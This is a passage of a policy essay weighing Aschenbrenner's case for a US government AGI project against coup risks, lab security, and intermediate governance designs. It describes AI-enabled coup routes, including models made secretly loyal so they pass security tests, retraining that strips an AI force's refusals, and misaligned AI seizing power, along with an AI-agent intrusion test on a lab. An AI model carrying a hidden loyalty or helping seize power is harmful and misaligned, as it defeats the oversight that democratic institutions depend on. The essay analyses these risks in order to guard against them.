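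Mowshowitz asks whether the members of Congress and the judges on Aschenbrenner's list would have "the keys to the ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This question explains his earlier objection that superintelligence invalidates the test these institutions passed. For more than two centuries, presidents have needed Congress for money, officials to carry out their orders, and soldiers to enforce them. Institutions that worked by refusing those things have no record of restraining a president who, with superintelligence, needs none of them. Mowshowitz adds that humans may well stay in the loop, but that this is no reason to think Congress will.

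### Robots and generals

Patel thought that dictatorship is the normal condition of mankind and that America has been lucky to escape it. He said one obstacle to a government seizing total power today is that many citizens own rifles. Aschenbrenner said the government could crush them. Patel pointed to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the American military had struggled to beat lightly armed opponents. Aschenbrenner said it could "just nuke the whole country", and Patel agreed. Aschenbrenner took this as support for his view that the law could restrain a government with superintelligence, since it already restrains a government with overwhelming force.

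No president has turned nuclear weapons on Americans, but that is weak evidence about what a president would do with a superintelligence. A president who wants to rule a country can't do it by destroying it. Ruling takes police to patrol the streets, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power stations, and all of them can stop working. Nuclear weapons can't replace these people, but a superintelligence with robots might be able to replace all of them.

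Patel asked what leverage the public would still have over a government with AGI. Aschenbrenner said that only the government would build robot armies, and that society has no leverage over the government now either. Patel disagreed, saying the government still wants people's capital. He then asked why a project with technology decades ahead of everyone else's would bother to trade with them. Aschenbrenner treated this as a separate question about how to distribute wealth, and said, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

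Parliaments won much of their power by refusing taxes to kings who needed the money. A government that drew its wealth from automated factories would depend less on taxes, so it would have less reason to ask anyone's consent.

In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner himself warns that one political leader could control an entire robotic army and police force that would be "perfectly obedient—no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". AI systems loyal to the dictator could check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Past dictatorships never lasted forever, he writes, but superintelligence could remove almost every threat that used to end them.

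The robots would protect a dictator in any country, not only in communist China, because they replace the people whose refusal to obey used to bring dictators down. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the restraints on the American government, but he also expects the government's AGI project to remake the armed forces rapidly. After that change, an American general could still refuse an order but would have few soldiers to withhold from the government.

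He could reply that an American president would start out under a constitution and a Chinese leader would not. The president would have to break or evade laws that people expect to see enforced, and that might deter an attempt. But once the robots obeyed one person, the mechanism he describes would protect that person as well in Washington as in Beijing.

Aschenbrenner partly sees the problem. He writes that it will be difficult "for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and that he dearly hopes Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Framers. But the Framers divided power among rivals rather than count on leaders to resist temptation. James Madison argued in 1788 that ambition must counteract ambition. Merging the leading labs into one project under the executive branch would instead concentrate power.

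A single government project is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's reason for supporting democracy. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers to trust competition, experimentation and the correction of errors. That is at least as good a reason for having several AI projects as for having one.

### An unlawful order in three chains of command

To see what automation removes, suppose a leader orders subordinates to stop Congress from meeting tomorrow. A president might do this to prevent the count of electoral votes that will end the president's term, or a company's chief executive might do it to block a law taking over the company's lab. The table shows what would happen to the order in today's military, in a company that has automated nearly all its work, and in a state project that has done the same.

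| Step | Today's military | Automated company | Automated state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | President | Chief executive | President |
| Who passes it on | Defense secretary and a senior general; either can refuse | Nobody, if the chief executive holds the credentials | Project director, who can refuse but whom the president can replace |
| Who plans it | Staff officers and military lawyers; any of them can refuse, stall or leak | AI, which refuses only if its training makes it | AI, which refuses only if its training makes it |
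| Who carries it out | Hundreds of soldiers; each can refuse | AI and robots, on the same condition | AI and robots, on the same condition |
| Who could stop it from outside | Other military units and the police | The police and the armed forces, while they are still stronger | Nobody, unless a rival lab or an ally has comparable AI |

In today's military, an order to help seize power can fail even if only some people refuse it. Most coups never start, because the plotters can't be sure how hundreds of strangers will react. In the automated state project, the president has to be sure of only one person, whom the president has chosen, though Senate confirmation makes that choice a little harder.

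Putting a human officer back at the last step would restore less of a safeguard than it seems to. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander today who has ninety seconds to decide on target recommendations from an AI system. The commander neither built nor reviewed the recommendations and cannot fully audit them, but is still legally responsible for them. A soldier outside the Capitol can recognize the building, but an officer approving items on a screen has to trust the system's description of them.

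The number of people who could refuse is nearly the same in the two automated columns, which supports Patel. The bottom row is worse for the government. A company that turns against the state has to face the army, at least until the company's AI becomes stronger than the army's. A president who turns The Project against Congress already commands the army, and if The Project has absorbed every leading lab, nobody outside it has an equivalent system.

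This comparison assumes that the AI obeys. If it doesn't, the president and the chief executive both lose control. A commenter on the LessWrong page for Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that a person who uses AI to seize power would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. That person has to trust the AI with the job and can't easily use other humans to control it at the same time. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but many past leaders have not been cautious.

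### AIs that follow the constitution

The outcomes in the middle rows of the table depend on how engineers train the AI, and Aschenbrenner's last check relies on this training. He told Patel that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, would let the government "program AIs to follow the constitution". The AIs would then refuse unconstitutional orders, as generals do.

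AI soldiers' refusal to follow unlawful orders is the only check on the essay's list that automation does not weaken, and it has some advantages over refusal by human soldiers. A president can't offer an AI soldier a promotion or threaten its family. Engineers can also test a model on thousands of invented orders before deployment, which no army can do with its generals. Many human armies have taken part in coups, so an AI force that reliably refused would be an improvement.

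Mowshowitz says the idea "absolutely will not work, even if you succeeded technically", and leaves the proof to the reader. His dismissal is too brief to settle the question, but the proposal does have serious difficulties.

It is often unclear from the constitution whether an order is lawful, and courts frequently settle the question years later, by a single vote. Until then, American military law lets soldiers assume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. An AI that followed the same rule would refuse to shoot senators. It might not refuse a power grab made up of smaller steps, such as an emergency decree or the dismissal of an inspector, if each came with a plausible legal opinion. An AI that refused whenever it saw a constitutional doubt would block those steps, but it would then be deciding constitutional questions itself while controlling an army, and no court could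 overrule it.

Whether an order is lawful also depends on facts. Police may detain a senator if a judge has issued a warrant, and an AI inside The Project would learn about the warrant from databases that The Project runs. Someone who controlled those databases could make an illegal arrest appear lawful, even to an AI that always follows the law.

Retraining is an even bigger problem, because whoever controls an AI's training can change what it will refuse, whereas a president cannot quickly change a general's conscience. Someone planning to seize power would therefore sensibly order the retraining first. Because every copy of a model has the same training, one successful change would remove the whole force's scruples at once. A human army has no such single point of failure. The real safeguard would therefore be outsiders who could stop the president from altering the model, or at least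 verify that the model in use was the one they had tested.

Government control would also require rules on how AI may be used, and the government and a lab have already fought over who sets them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, in a dispute over fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praised the refusal but added that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". Tegmark, who chairs the institute, wanted Congress to put the limits into law.

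Tegmark agrees with half of the legitimacy argument, since he doesn't think a private company should decide what the armed forces may do with AI. But the dispute casts doubt on the other half, that government control would prevent abuse of power, because the executive branch, which would run The Project, was the party that refused to accept the limits. The president's own department is unlikely to insist that AI systems refuse a president's orders.

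### One project or several

Patel raised the state-coup objection in conversation, and in April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought worked it out in detail. Their paper, *AI-enabled coups*, describes how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build the AI could make it secretly loyal to someone, so that it passes every security test and later acts for that person. Or a few insiders could keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

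Moving superintelligence from a company to the state would make some of these routes harder and others easier. Replacing people with loyal machines is mainly an option for heads of state and military commanders, because a chief executive has no soldiers to replace. Secret loyalties are mainly an option for the lab, and government inspectors might well catch them. Exclusive access is an option for whoever runs the most advanced system, whether in a company or the state. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with Davidson about the work, covers coups by sitting executives and the downsides of making AIs loyal to the law.

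The three researchers want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Buying from more than one supplier is incompatible with The Project as Aschenbrenner describes it, because merging the leading labs leaves the government with only one.

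Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds several ways in which merging Western AGI projects into one would concentrate power. The combined project would have more resources than any single lab and no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also have closer ties to the White House, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

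The researchers link each of these to coups. Insiders could more easily keep the most advanced systems to themselves if no rival was selling something similar. A secret loyalty would be more likely to go unnoticed if few people outside the project understood the technology. A merged project would also leave fewer independent centers of power to resist a coup once it began.

The authors think good design could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would spread access. Congress could limit the project's ties to the rest of the government and require it to publish what its systems can do and what risks they pose. It could also bar the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in the media or lobbying. But these limits would rest on policy, not competition. A monopoly that stopped sharing its models would break a rule,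 but it wouldn't lose customers to rivals as a company that stopped selling its best product would. The authors ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power", and they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* goes further, arguing that after a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would decide what happens next in the world. It might hand power back, for example by giving the model weights to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice". On this analysis, whoever ran The Project would also decide when the emergency was over and civilian uses could begin.

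The 2024 piece, which its authors call a rough research note, claims at its strongest that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that it is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. This conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems escaping human control is under 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to end the race between American labs.

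They also list ways they could be wrong. There may be reliable ways, not yet thought of, to control a single project. Regulation may fail to slow down competing labs, and it may be impossible to protect several labs from theft. Each of these possibilities, if true, would strengthen Aschenbrenner's case.

### The case for starting early

Aschenbrenner could give a better reply than the ones he gave Patel. Keeping the labs private would not keep superintelligence from the president, because the government can take over a private lab, and Aschenbrenner expects it to do so as soon as one succeeds. Private development would then risk a coup by a chief executive before the takeover and another by the president after it. A takeover during a crisis would also be the least restrained kind, with no confirmed director, no inspectors and no agreed rules about what the AI must refuse. If the president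 will eventually command the system, it is better to build the checks while Congress still controls the money and the staff can still resign.

This answers Patel's matrix by replacing its comparison between a company and a government. The choice is now between a government project that starts early, with some checks, and a private project that the government seizes late, with none. Forethought's worry about the merger applies to both.

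The reply assumes that the late seizure would happen, but there might never be a single system for a president to seize if several labs stayed close in capability and the law kept them independent. The reply also depends on an earlier and more orderly project than the one Aschenbrenner forecasts. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and a project that began in a panic in 2027 or 2028 would have most of the faults of the late seizure.

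Starting early would also require a president to cooperate. Congress could make its funding conditional on outside inspectors, a rule that no one person may retrain the models, and a second, independent supplier of AI for the armed forces. But the president would have to sign those limits into law, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto.

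## Is there an option between startups and a government project?

Aschenbrenner calls The Project "the only way", but most of his reasons are not about who deserves to command a superintelligence. He argues that a private lab can't keep its model weights from foreign spies, that rival labs will cut corners on safety, that regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion, and that publishing the models would arm everyone. If he is right, the labs could not stay as they were in 2024. But his reasons do not clearly rule out arrangements, proposed by several writers, in which companies keep building AI and the state takes some control.

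### Can a private lab keep out a state's spies?

In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs that go into training. A rival who learns the secrets still has to build a model, but Aschenbrenner thinks they could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He most fears that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion at once, and America would lose its lead and the time to make the technology safe.

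Aschenbrenner thinks private AI companies could protect their secrets much better than they did in 2024. Trading firms such as Jane Street protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He argues that the labs had not copied these firms because a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind its competitors, even though the country would gain if every lab accepted it. That is a good argument for a security rule that binds all the labs, but an ordinary regulator could impose one.

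He wants more than a rule because of the threat from the most capable states. He cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its first priority. Getting the odds below 10% would take "more or less, a government project". Published work supports a weaker claim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping such a theft may be impossible without government assistance.

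Government help with security falls well short of government command. Aschenbrenner's list of necessary security measures includes data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA). The government could provide all of this to a private company. He told Patel that intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security "at the very least", but the chief executive of a lab under government guard could still decide what the AI does. So his claim that security alone is enough to require The Project goes too far.

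Government control would not guarantee security either. Aschenbrenner's own examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a national project built from today's supply chains could install Chinese backdoors in its own data centers. Strict security also has a drawback, whoever provides it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against top state spies would greatly slow research on safety as well as on capabilities.

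### The Cathedral intrusion and the OpenAI arrest

Two incidents in the fall of 2026 give some evidence of how well the labs protect themselves. In the first, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to attack Anthropic under a program that lets outsiders test the company's defenses. The agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Anthropic says they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

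Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent days attacking the company's own software without success, and that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives these details, citing the Washington Post, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). The Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

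Both companies have a stake in how people see the story. Cathedral makes offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military (Constantin 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*), so it gains if the labs seem vulnerable. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

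The intrusion is better evidence about algorithmic secrets than about weights. A company can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places, but knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which is why RAND considers it far harder to contain. Cathedral's agents got into some of those messages, though nobody outside the two companies knows whether the messages contained anything a rival could use. The weights stayed safe, but that is weak evidence of how they would fare against China, which would have years instead of hours, could bribe or threaten employees, and would not report what it found.

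The second incident involved an insider. On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices, as TechSpot reports in *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. Officials told reporters that he was trying to record conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). His defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

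If the allegation is true, it fits Aschenbrenner's complaint that labs hire people without vetting them and give them too much freedom. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its staff found the device about two days after it was installed. The FBI then made the arrest. In this case, a private company and the government worked together without either commanding the other. The charge is intercepting conversations, not espionage, and it doesn't establish who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings.

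Neither incident tests the main premise, that a private lab would lose its weights to a state determined to take them. The public might not hear of such a theft for years, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Guarding the weights also can't stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, as long as the American models are on sale.

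### Racing labs and slow rules

Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that competing labs would not pause even if they needed to. During an intelligence explosion, the leading developer might need to stop for some months to check that its systems are under control, but a lab that stopped alone would let its rivals overtake it. Merging the American labs would remove that pressure between them, but so would a rule that made them all stop together. Neither would remove the pressure from China, and Aschenbrenner wants whoever runs The Project "to build AGI, and to build it fast".

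Patel doubted that a merger would speed things up. Several companies had their own teams training large models, and he asked who would decide when to gamble on an uncertain design. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google had merged its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, with only minor trouble. Patel replied that both labs already belonged to the same company and had merged at a much earlier stage.

Aschenbrenner imagines regulators spending years on tests and standards while the technology changes every week. When Patel asked whether The Project would suffer from the same bureaucracy, Aschenbrenner described how hard the decisions would be, which does not explain why a government project would make them faster.

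In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) shares the worry about speed. He notes that nobody runs a military campaign by issuing regulations, and he expects that fast progress in AI will likewise need competent people who are free to decide. But he concludes that quick decisions don't require the government to own the company or merge it with others. He would have the company meet regularly with a government task force, or have officials work inside it.

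A government can act quickly against a private lab. In June 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided the safeguards were adequate and cleared Mythos for companies and government agencies (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

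The government did not need a new law or ownership of the company. But it acted after the models were on sale, and on a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, about a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). An intelligence explosion would happen inside a lab, with models no customer had seen, so there might be nobody outside to warn the government. A government that wanted to stop one would need inspectors inside the lab.

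Open release matters less to the choice between companies and the state. Aschenbrenner objects to publishing the newest models, but he told Patel that releasing models about two years behind the leaders is "super valuable", provided they don't help attackers more than defenders. A company that sells access to its model but keeps the weights secret doesn't arm everyone, so his objection applies to it only if somebody steals the weights. The objection therefore adds little to the argument about security.

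### What the intermediate designs propose

Patel's alternative keeps several competing companies. Regulation would force them to improve their security, with government help. They would also need to consult the president's national security adviser before starting the next large training run. They would sell AGI widely and train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with bioweapons.

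Patel and Aschenbrenner both liked Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020. Private companies developed the vaccines, and the government promised to buy huge numbers of doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Patel called the program a private effort and the only part of the government's Covid response that worked. Aschenbrenner stressed the government's purchases and said The Project would probably look much like Warp Speed.

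They could agree on Operation Warp Speed as an example because it shows only that public money can speed up private research. It doesn't help answer the hard question of who should control the product while it is still in the laboratory, because a company with a new vaccine is no threat to the government.

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, predict that the government will gradually tighten its control as its security concerns grow. They say they are forecasting this, not recommending it. They list thirteen groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, the government could post permanent officials in the labs, as it does at nuclear power plants, or require its approval for large training runs. It could appoint directors, or take a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions. It could require a switch that lets a federal agency turn an AI system off.

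The most severe measures in their list include buying a company outright, so soft nationalization can end in full nationalization. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology startup whose AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. For most purposes, however, they think control matters more than ownership. A government could direct how AI affects national security while owning little or none of the labs. Conversely, Zimmermann notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies, which could bring in a great deal of money without giving the government control of the AI.

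Bostrom would let people and governments all over the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host country could set safety standards, vet a company's staff and halt its development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively. To make that promise credible, the company might put data centers in several countries and give foreign governments keys that together could shut down the American ones. This would make a seizure harder but leave more sites to defend against spies.

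Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared control equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

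The calculation shows how few people an American project would represent. But both figures reflect great inequality, and they measure different things. Citizens can vote regardless of wealth, while shareholders' votes depend on how many shares they can afford. The legitimacy argument is about who may command a weapon, and few people think anyone should be able to buy that right.

The last row of the table is the contractor form of The Project.

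| Design | Who owns the lab | Who protects the weights | Who has the final say over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's supervised firms | Private investors | The companies, with government help | The companies, within the law and after consulting the White House on large training runs |
| Operation Warp Speed | Private investors | Not specified | The companies until delivery, then the government for what it has bought |
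| Soft nationalization | Mostly private investors; the state may take a stake | The companies, under federal rules and audits | The companies under mild measures, the government under severe ones |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The companies, with rules from the host country | Divided: the government can block the companies, and they can refuse to sell to it |
| Boeing-style contractor | Private investors | Intelligence agencies | The government under the contract; the company in practice if it keeps the weights |

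### Who would hold the weights?

To satisfy the legitimacy argument, a design has to prevent a company from using a superintelligence as a weapon without the government's permission, and let the government use the system without the company's consent. A government veto meets only the first requirement.

Patel's supervised firms would satisfy the legitimacy argument as long as the government was stronger than the firms. Anthropic obeyed the export controls in June 2026, as any company that can't resist the police would. But if a lab's AI could defeat the police, a legal duty to consult the White House would bind the lab only while its chief executive chose to obey it. Aschenbrenner pressed Patel on whether Dario Amodei would be the one to launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centers. Patel could have answered that Anthropic would supply the model and the military would launch the attack, but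 that arrangement would make Anthropic a defense contractor.

Bostrom deliberately rejects the second condition. He wants a "dual veto", in which the company and the government each have enough power to restrain the other. People who believe that elected governments must command every major weapon can't accept that, but those who worry more about a president using superintelligence to seize power might prefer it to The Project, because the president would need the company's cooperation.

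The contractor form seems to satisfy the argument in one respect, since private companies already build weapons that the government commands. But delivering a model means sending a copy of a file, so the lab would still have its own copy afterward. A contract that let the lab keep the weights would go against the nuclear rule that no contractor may possess a finished weapon.

Boeing can't use a bomber against anyone after delivering it, but a lab that delivered a superintelligence could keep running the original on its own chips. The lab could also use the system to design a better one, and the government's copy would soon be outdated. If the government had no copy and could only use the system on the lab's computers, it would depend on the lab even more, because a dispute started by either side could end its access. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 amid the government's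 dispute with Anthropic, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel that the government could take over the labs' computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A lab with the weights but no chips could do little harm. But an order under the Act is only a legal command, so it would have to take effect before the lab had a system powerful enough to let it defy the government.

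Nuclear weapons production is a better example to follow than Boeing. At the Pantex plant in Texas, a private contractor's employees assemble American nuclear warheads, but the government owns the plant and every weapon in it. A government-owned data center could work the same way, with a lab's researchers training the model on machines the lab did not control. The companies could keep their staff, brands and civilian business. This arrangement would satisfy both conditions without nationalizing the companies, but it would also give the president the undivided control that makes a self-coup possible.

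A compromise would be to encrypt the weights so that running the model required two keys, one held by the lab and one by the government. Aschenbrenner's security list already requires several people to sign off before any code runs. But two keys would give the lab a veto over the government, as in Bostrom's model, and a third key held by Congress or a court would slow decisions that Aschenbrenner thinks must be made fast. In Situational Awareness he calls the details of the government's arrangement with the labs "a story for another day". Until someone settles who holds the keys, a Boeing-style contract could leave a chief executive in command of a superintelligence, which is what he wants The Project to prevent.

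## Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner considers The Project inevitable, so he thinks somebody will have to decide who controls it. He predicts a causal chain in which AI's abilities jump, experts come to agree on what is coming, a demonstration frightens officials, and the state then acts all at once. In 2026 a demonstration did frighten officials, and the US government intervened in the AI industry several times, but it has not publicly started anything that fits his description of The Project.

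### From shock to state action

Aschenbrenner used 2023 as his benchmark for growth in political awareness, because that year AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He thought a couple more years like that would make drastic measures thinkable. He expected that in 2025 or 2026 AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year, and that some companies would be worth $10 trillion.

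In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that each advance will win over more skeptics, until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. He expects the first "genuinely terrifying" demonstrations at about the same time, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the American labs is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. Officials will then ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project, and soon they will see no alternative.

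Leopold Aschenbrenner concludes in Situational Awareness that officials can't see far ahead when a threat grows exponentially, but respond on a huge scale once it is close. One of his two historical cases is Covid. He writes that in late February 2020 he was in despair about the virus while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

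The other case is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that such a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt's officials set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 in research funding. When the British concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be built, the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

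These cases show that a government can act suddenly after a slow start. They are weak evidence of how often alarm leads to a state project, because Aschenbrenner picked two cases in which the state did act. But in one of his examples of espionage, the US government learned in 2015 that its security clearance files had been stolen, and it did not respond with anything like a wartime mobilization.

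Covid also put more pressure on politicians than AI has so far, because people were dying in every state. Even then, Congress spent most of the relief money replacing lost income and keeping businesses from failing, and did not take over an industry.

The bomb is a closer parallel, with the large difference that the state had to create the industry itself. In 1941 no company would have built uranium enrichment plants on its own, because there was no market for enriched uranium. By 2026 private investors had already paid for an AI industry with hundreds of millions of customers, so a frightened government has cheaper options than a Manhattan Project. It can buy the companies' models or forbid their sale to certain people.

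### What would follow if the forecast were right

Aschenbrenner titles the last part of his argument "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He also calls the project the only sane option, which is a judgment about what ought to happen. Both claims could be true, but evidence that the project will happen is not evidence that it should.

If nothing anyone does will prevent The Project, it makes sense to prepare for it by deciding who should lead it, what courts could review and which orders its AI systems should refuse. Someone who expects The Project to be a disaster has at least as much reason to work on its safeguards as someone who welcomes it.

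Aschenbrenner also argues that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better". This does not follow from inevitability alone. It also depends on his claim that a couple of extra years would let the government secure the labs, prepare key officials and build a merged lab that works. That claim is reasonable, but starting early would also put the technology under the president's control for longer and, as Patel objected, commit the state before anyone knew how fast AI was advancing.

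Inevitability also does not show that The Project would be good, or that researchers will have a duty to join it, as Aschenbrenner tells them. Resistance could still matter, because opponents who could not stop The Project might get the government to contract with the labs instead of taking them over, or get Congress the power to send inspectors.

Aschenbrenner's account of timing weakens his claim that the open question is "not if but when". He says people can still influence when The Project happens, but he also expects the intelligence explosion to take about a year. If political choices can delay The Project by two years, they can delay it until after superintelligence exists, when there may be nothing left for it to do. His claim holds only if a delayed project would still start early enough to matter.

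His broad definition of The Project also makes the forecast harder to refute. In its weakest form, the forecast is only that superintelligence will be "in some way" mainly a matter of national security. Heavy military interest in AI would confirm that, even if the labs never merged. The legitimacy argument requires something close to a merged lab, because a government that only buys and tests models does not command them.

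### Money, timing and candor

Soon after the essays came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht gave three reasons in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’* to doubt the sequence of events. The first was that investors might lose patience before AGI arrived. Training clusters on the scale Aschenbrenner projected would need unprecedented returns, but businesses in 2024 were adopting AI slowly because of its cost, its unreliability and the risk of lawsuits.

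Leicht also thought the forecast undermined itself. It is hard to see why anyone would pay to build AGI if getting close attracts foreign spies and succeeding means the government takes it.

Investors have so far kept funding the labs, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public. The second part of the objection is harder to judge from this funding, because investors who don't expect The Project to happen would not be deterred by it. Some may also expect to profit from a takeover, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

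Leicht's second objection was about timing. Aschenbrenner describes early AGI as fairly easy to control, with failures that do little harm, so it seems unlikely to cause a disaster that would prompt the government to act. Superintelligence then follows in less than a year, too soon for a slow government to organize a huge project. The government therefore has to become alarmed in a narrow window, once there is no doubt about the technology but while there is still time to move the research under state control. Leicht points out that it could miss this window for minor reasons. A terrorist attack using AI might fail, more urgent news might draw attention away from a new capability, or China might keep its own project secret.

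Mowshowitz also doubts that governments will respond in time. Aschenbrenner agrees that the government will be late, but assumes it will not be too late. A late Covid lockdown was still possible and did some good, but a merged lab that was only half organized when the intelligence explosion began might do very little.

How much time the government needs depends on what it wants to do. Officials might be able to take control of a data center quickly, with a private visit and a firm request. The government can also stop something quickly, as in June 2026, when Anthropic received an order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took its two newest models offline the same day. Building a working research organization under state control takes much longer, and Leicht's objection is strongest there.

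Leicht's third objection was that the labs would read the forecast too. If their leaders expected nationalization, they might keep each new model just below the level that would alarm Washington. They might also understate what their systems could do, or stockpile computing power and skip a generation, so that the jump to AGI came without warning. He added that this would damage safety work, because many safety methods rely on gradual and visible progress.

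Anthropic warned publicly about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is some evidence against concealment, though outsiders can only judge the models they know about.

Leicht also expected labs to use political influence to prevent intervention, and Washington does seem open to influence. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order included no mandatory powers over the companies, yet a few last-minute phone calls stopped it, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026). Trump did sign a voluntary order early the next month, but the sudden state action Aschenbrenner describes requires a government that is much harder to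 sway.

### The technologies that stayed private

Even a government that recognizes AGI's importance in time might not want its own project. An online reply to the essays that compared AI with electricity argues that states rarely need to monopolize a technology to keep a military lead. The B-2 bomber depends on jet engines and electric power, but the government leaves most production of both to private companies. It guards the last few steps, such as the blueprints, because a rival can't build the aircraft without them. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the government directly controls far more of their supply chain than is usual for weapons.

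The reply then uses Aschenbrenner's own idea of unhobbling to argue against him. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a program that gave it tools and a way to plan its work. If much of a model's usefulness comes from what people build around it, the armed forces could buy the same model as everyone else and keep only their own additions secret, which they already know how to do.

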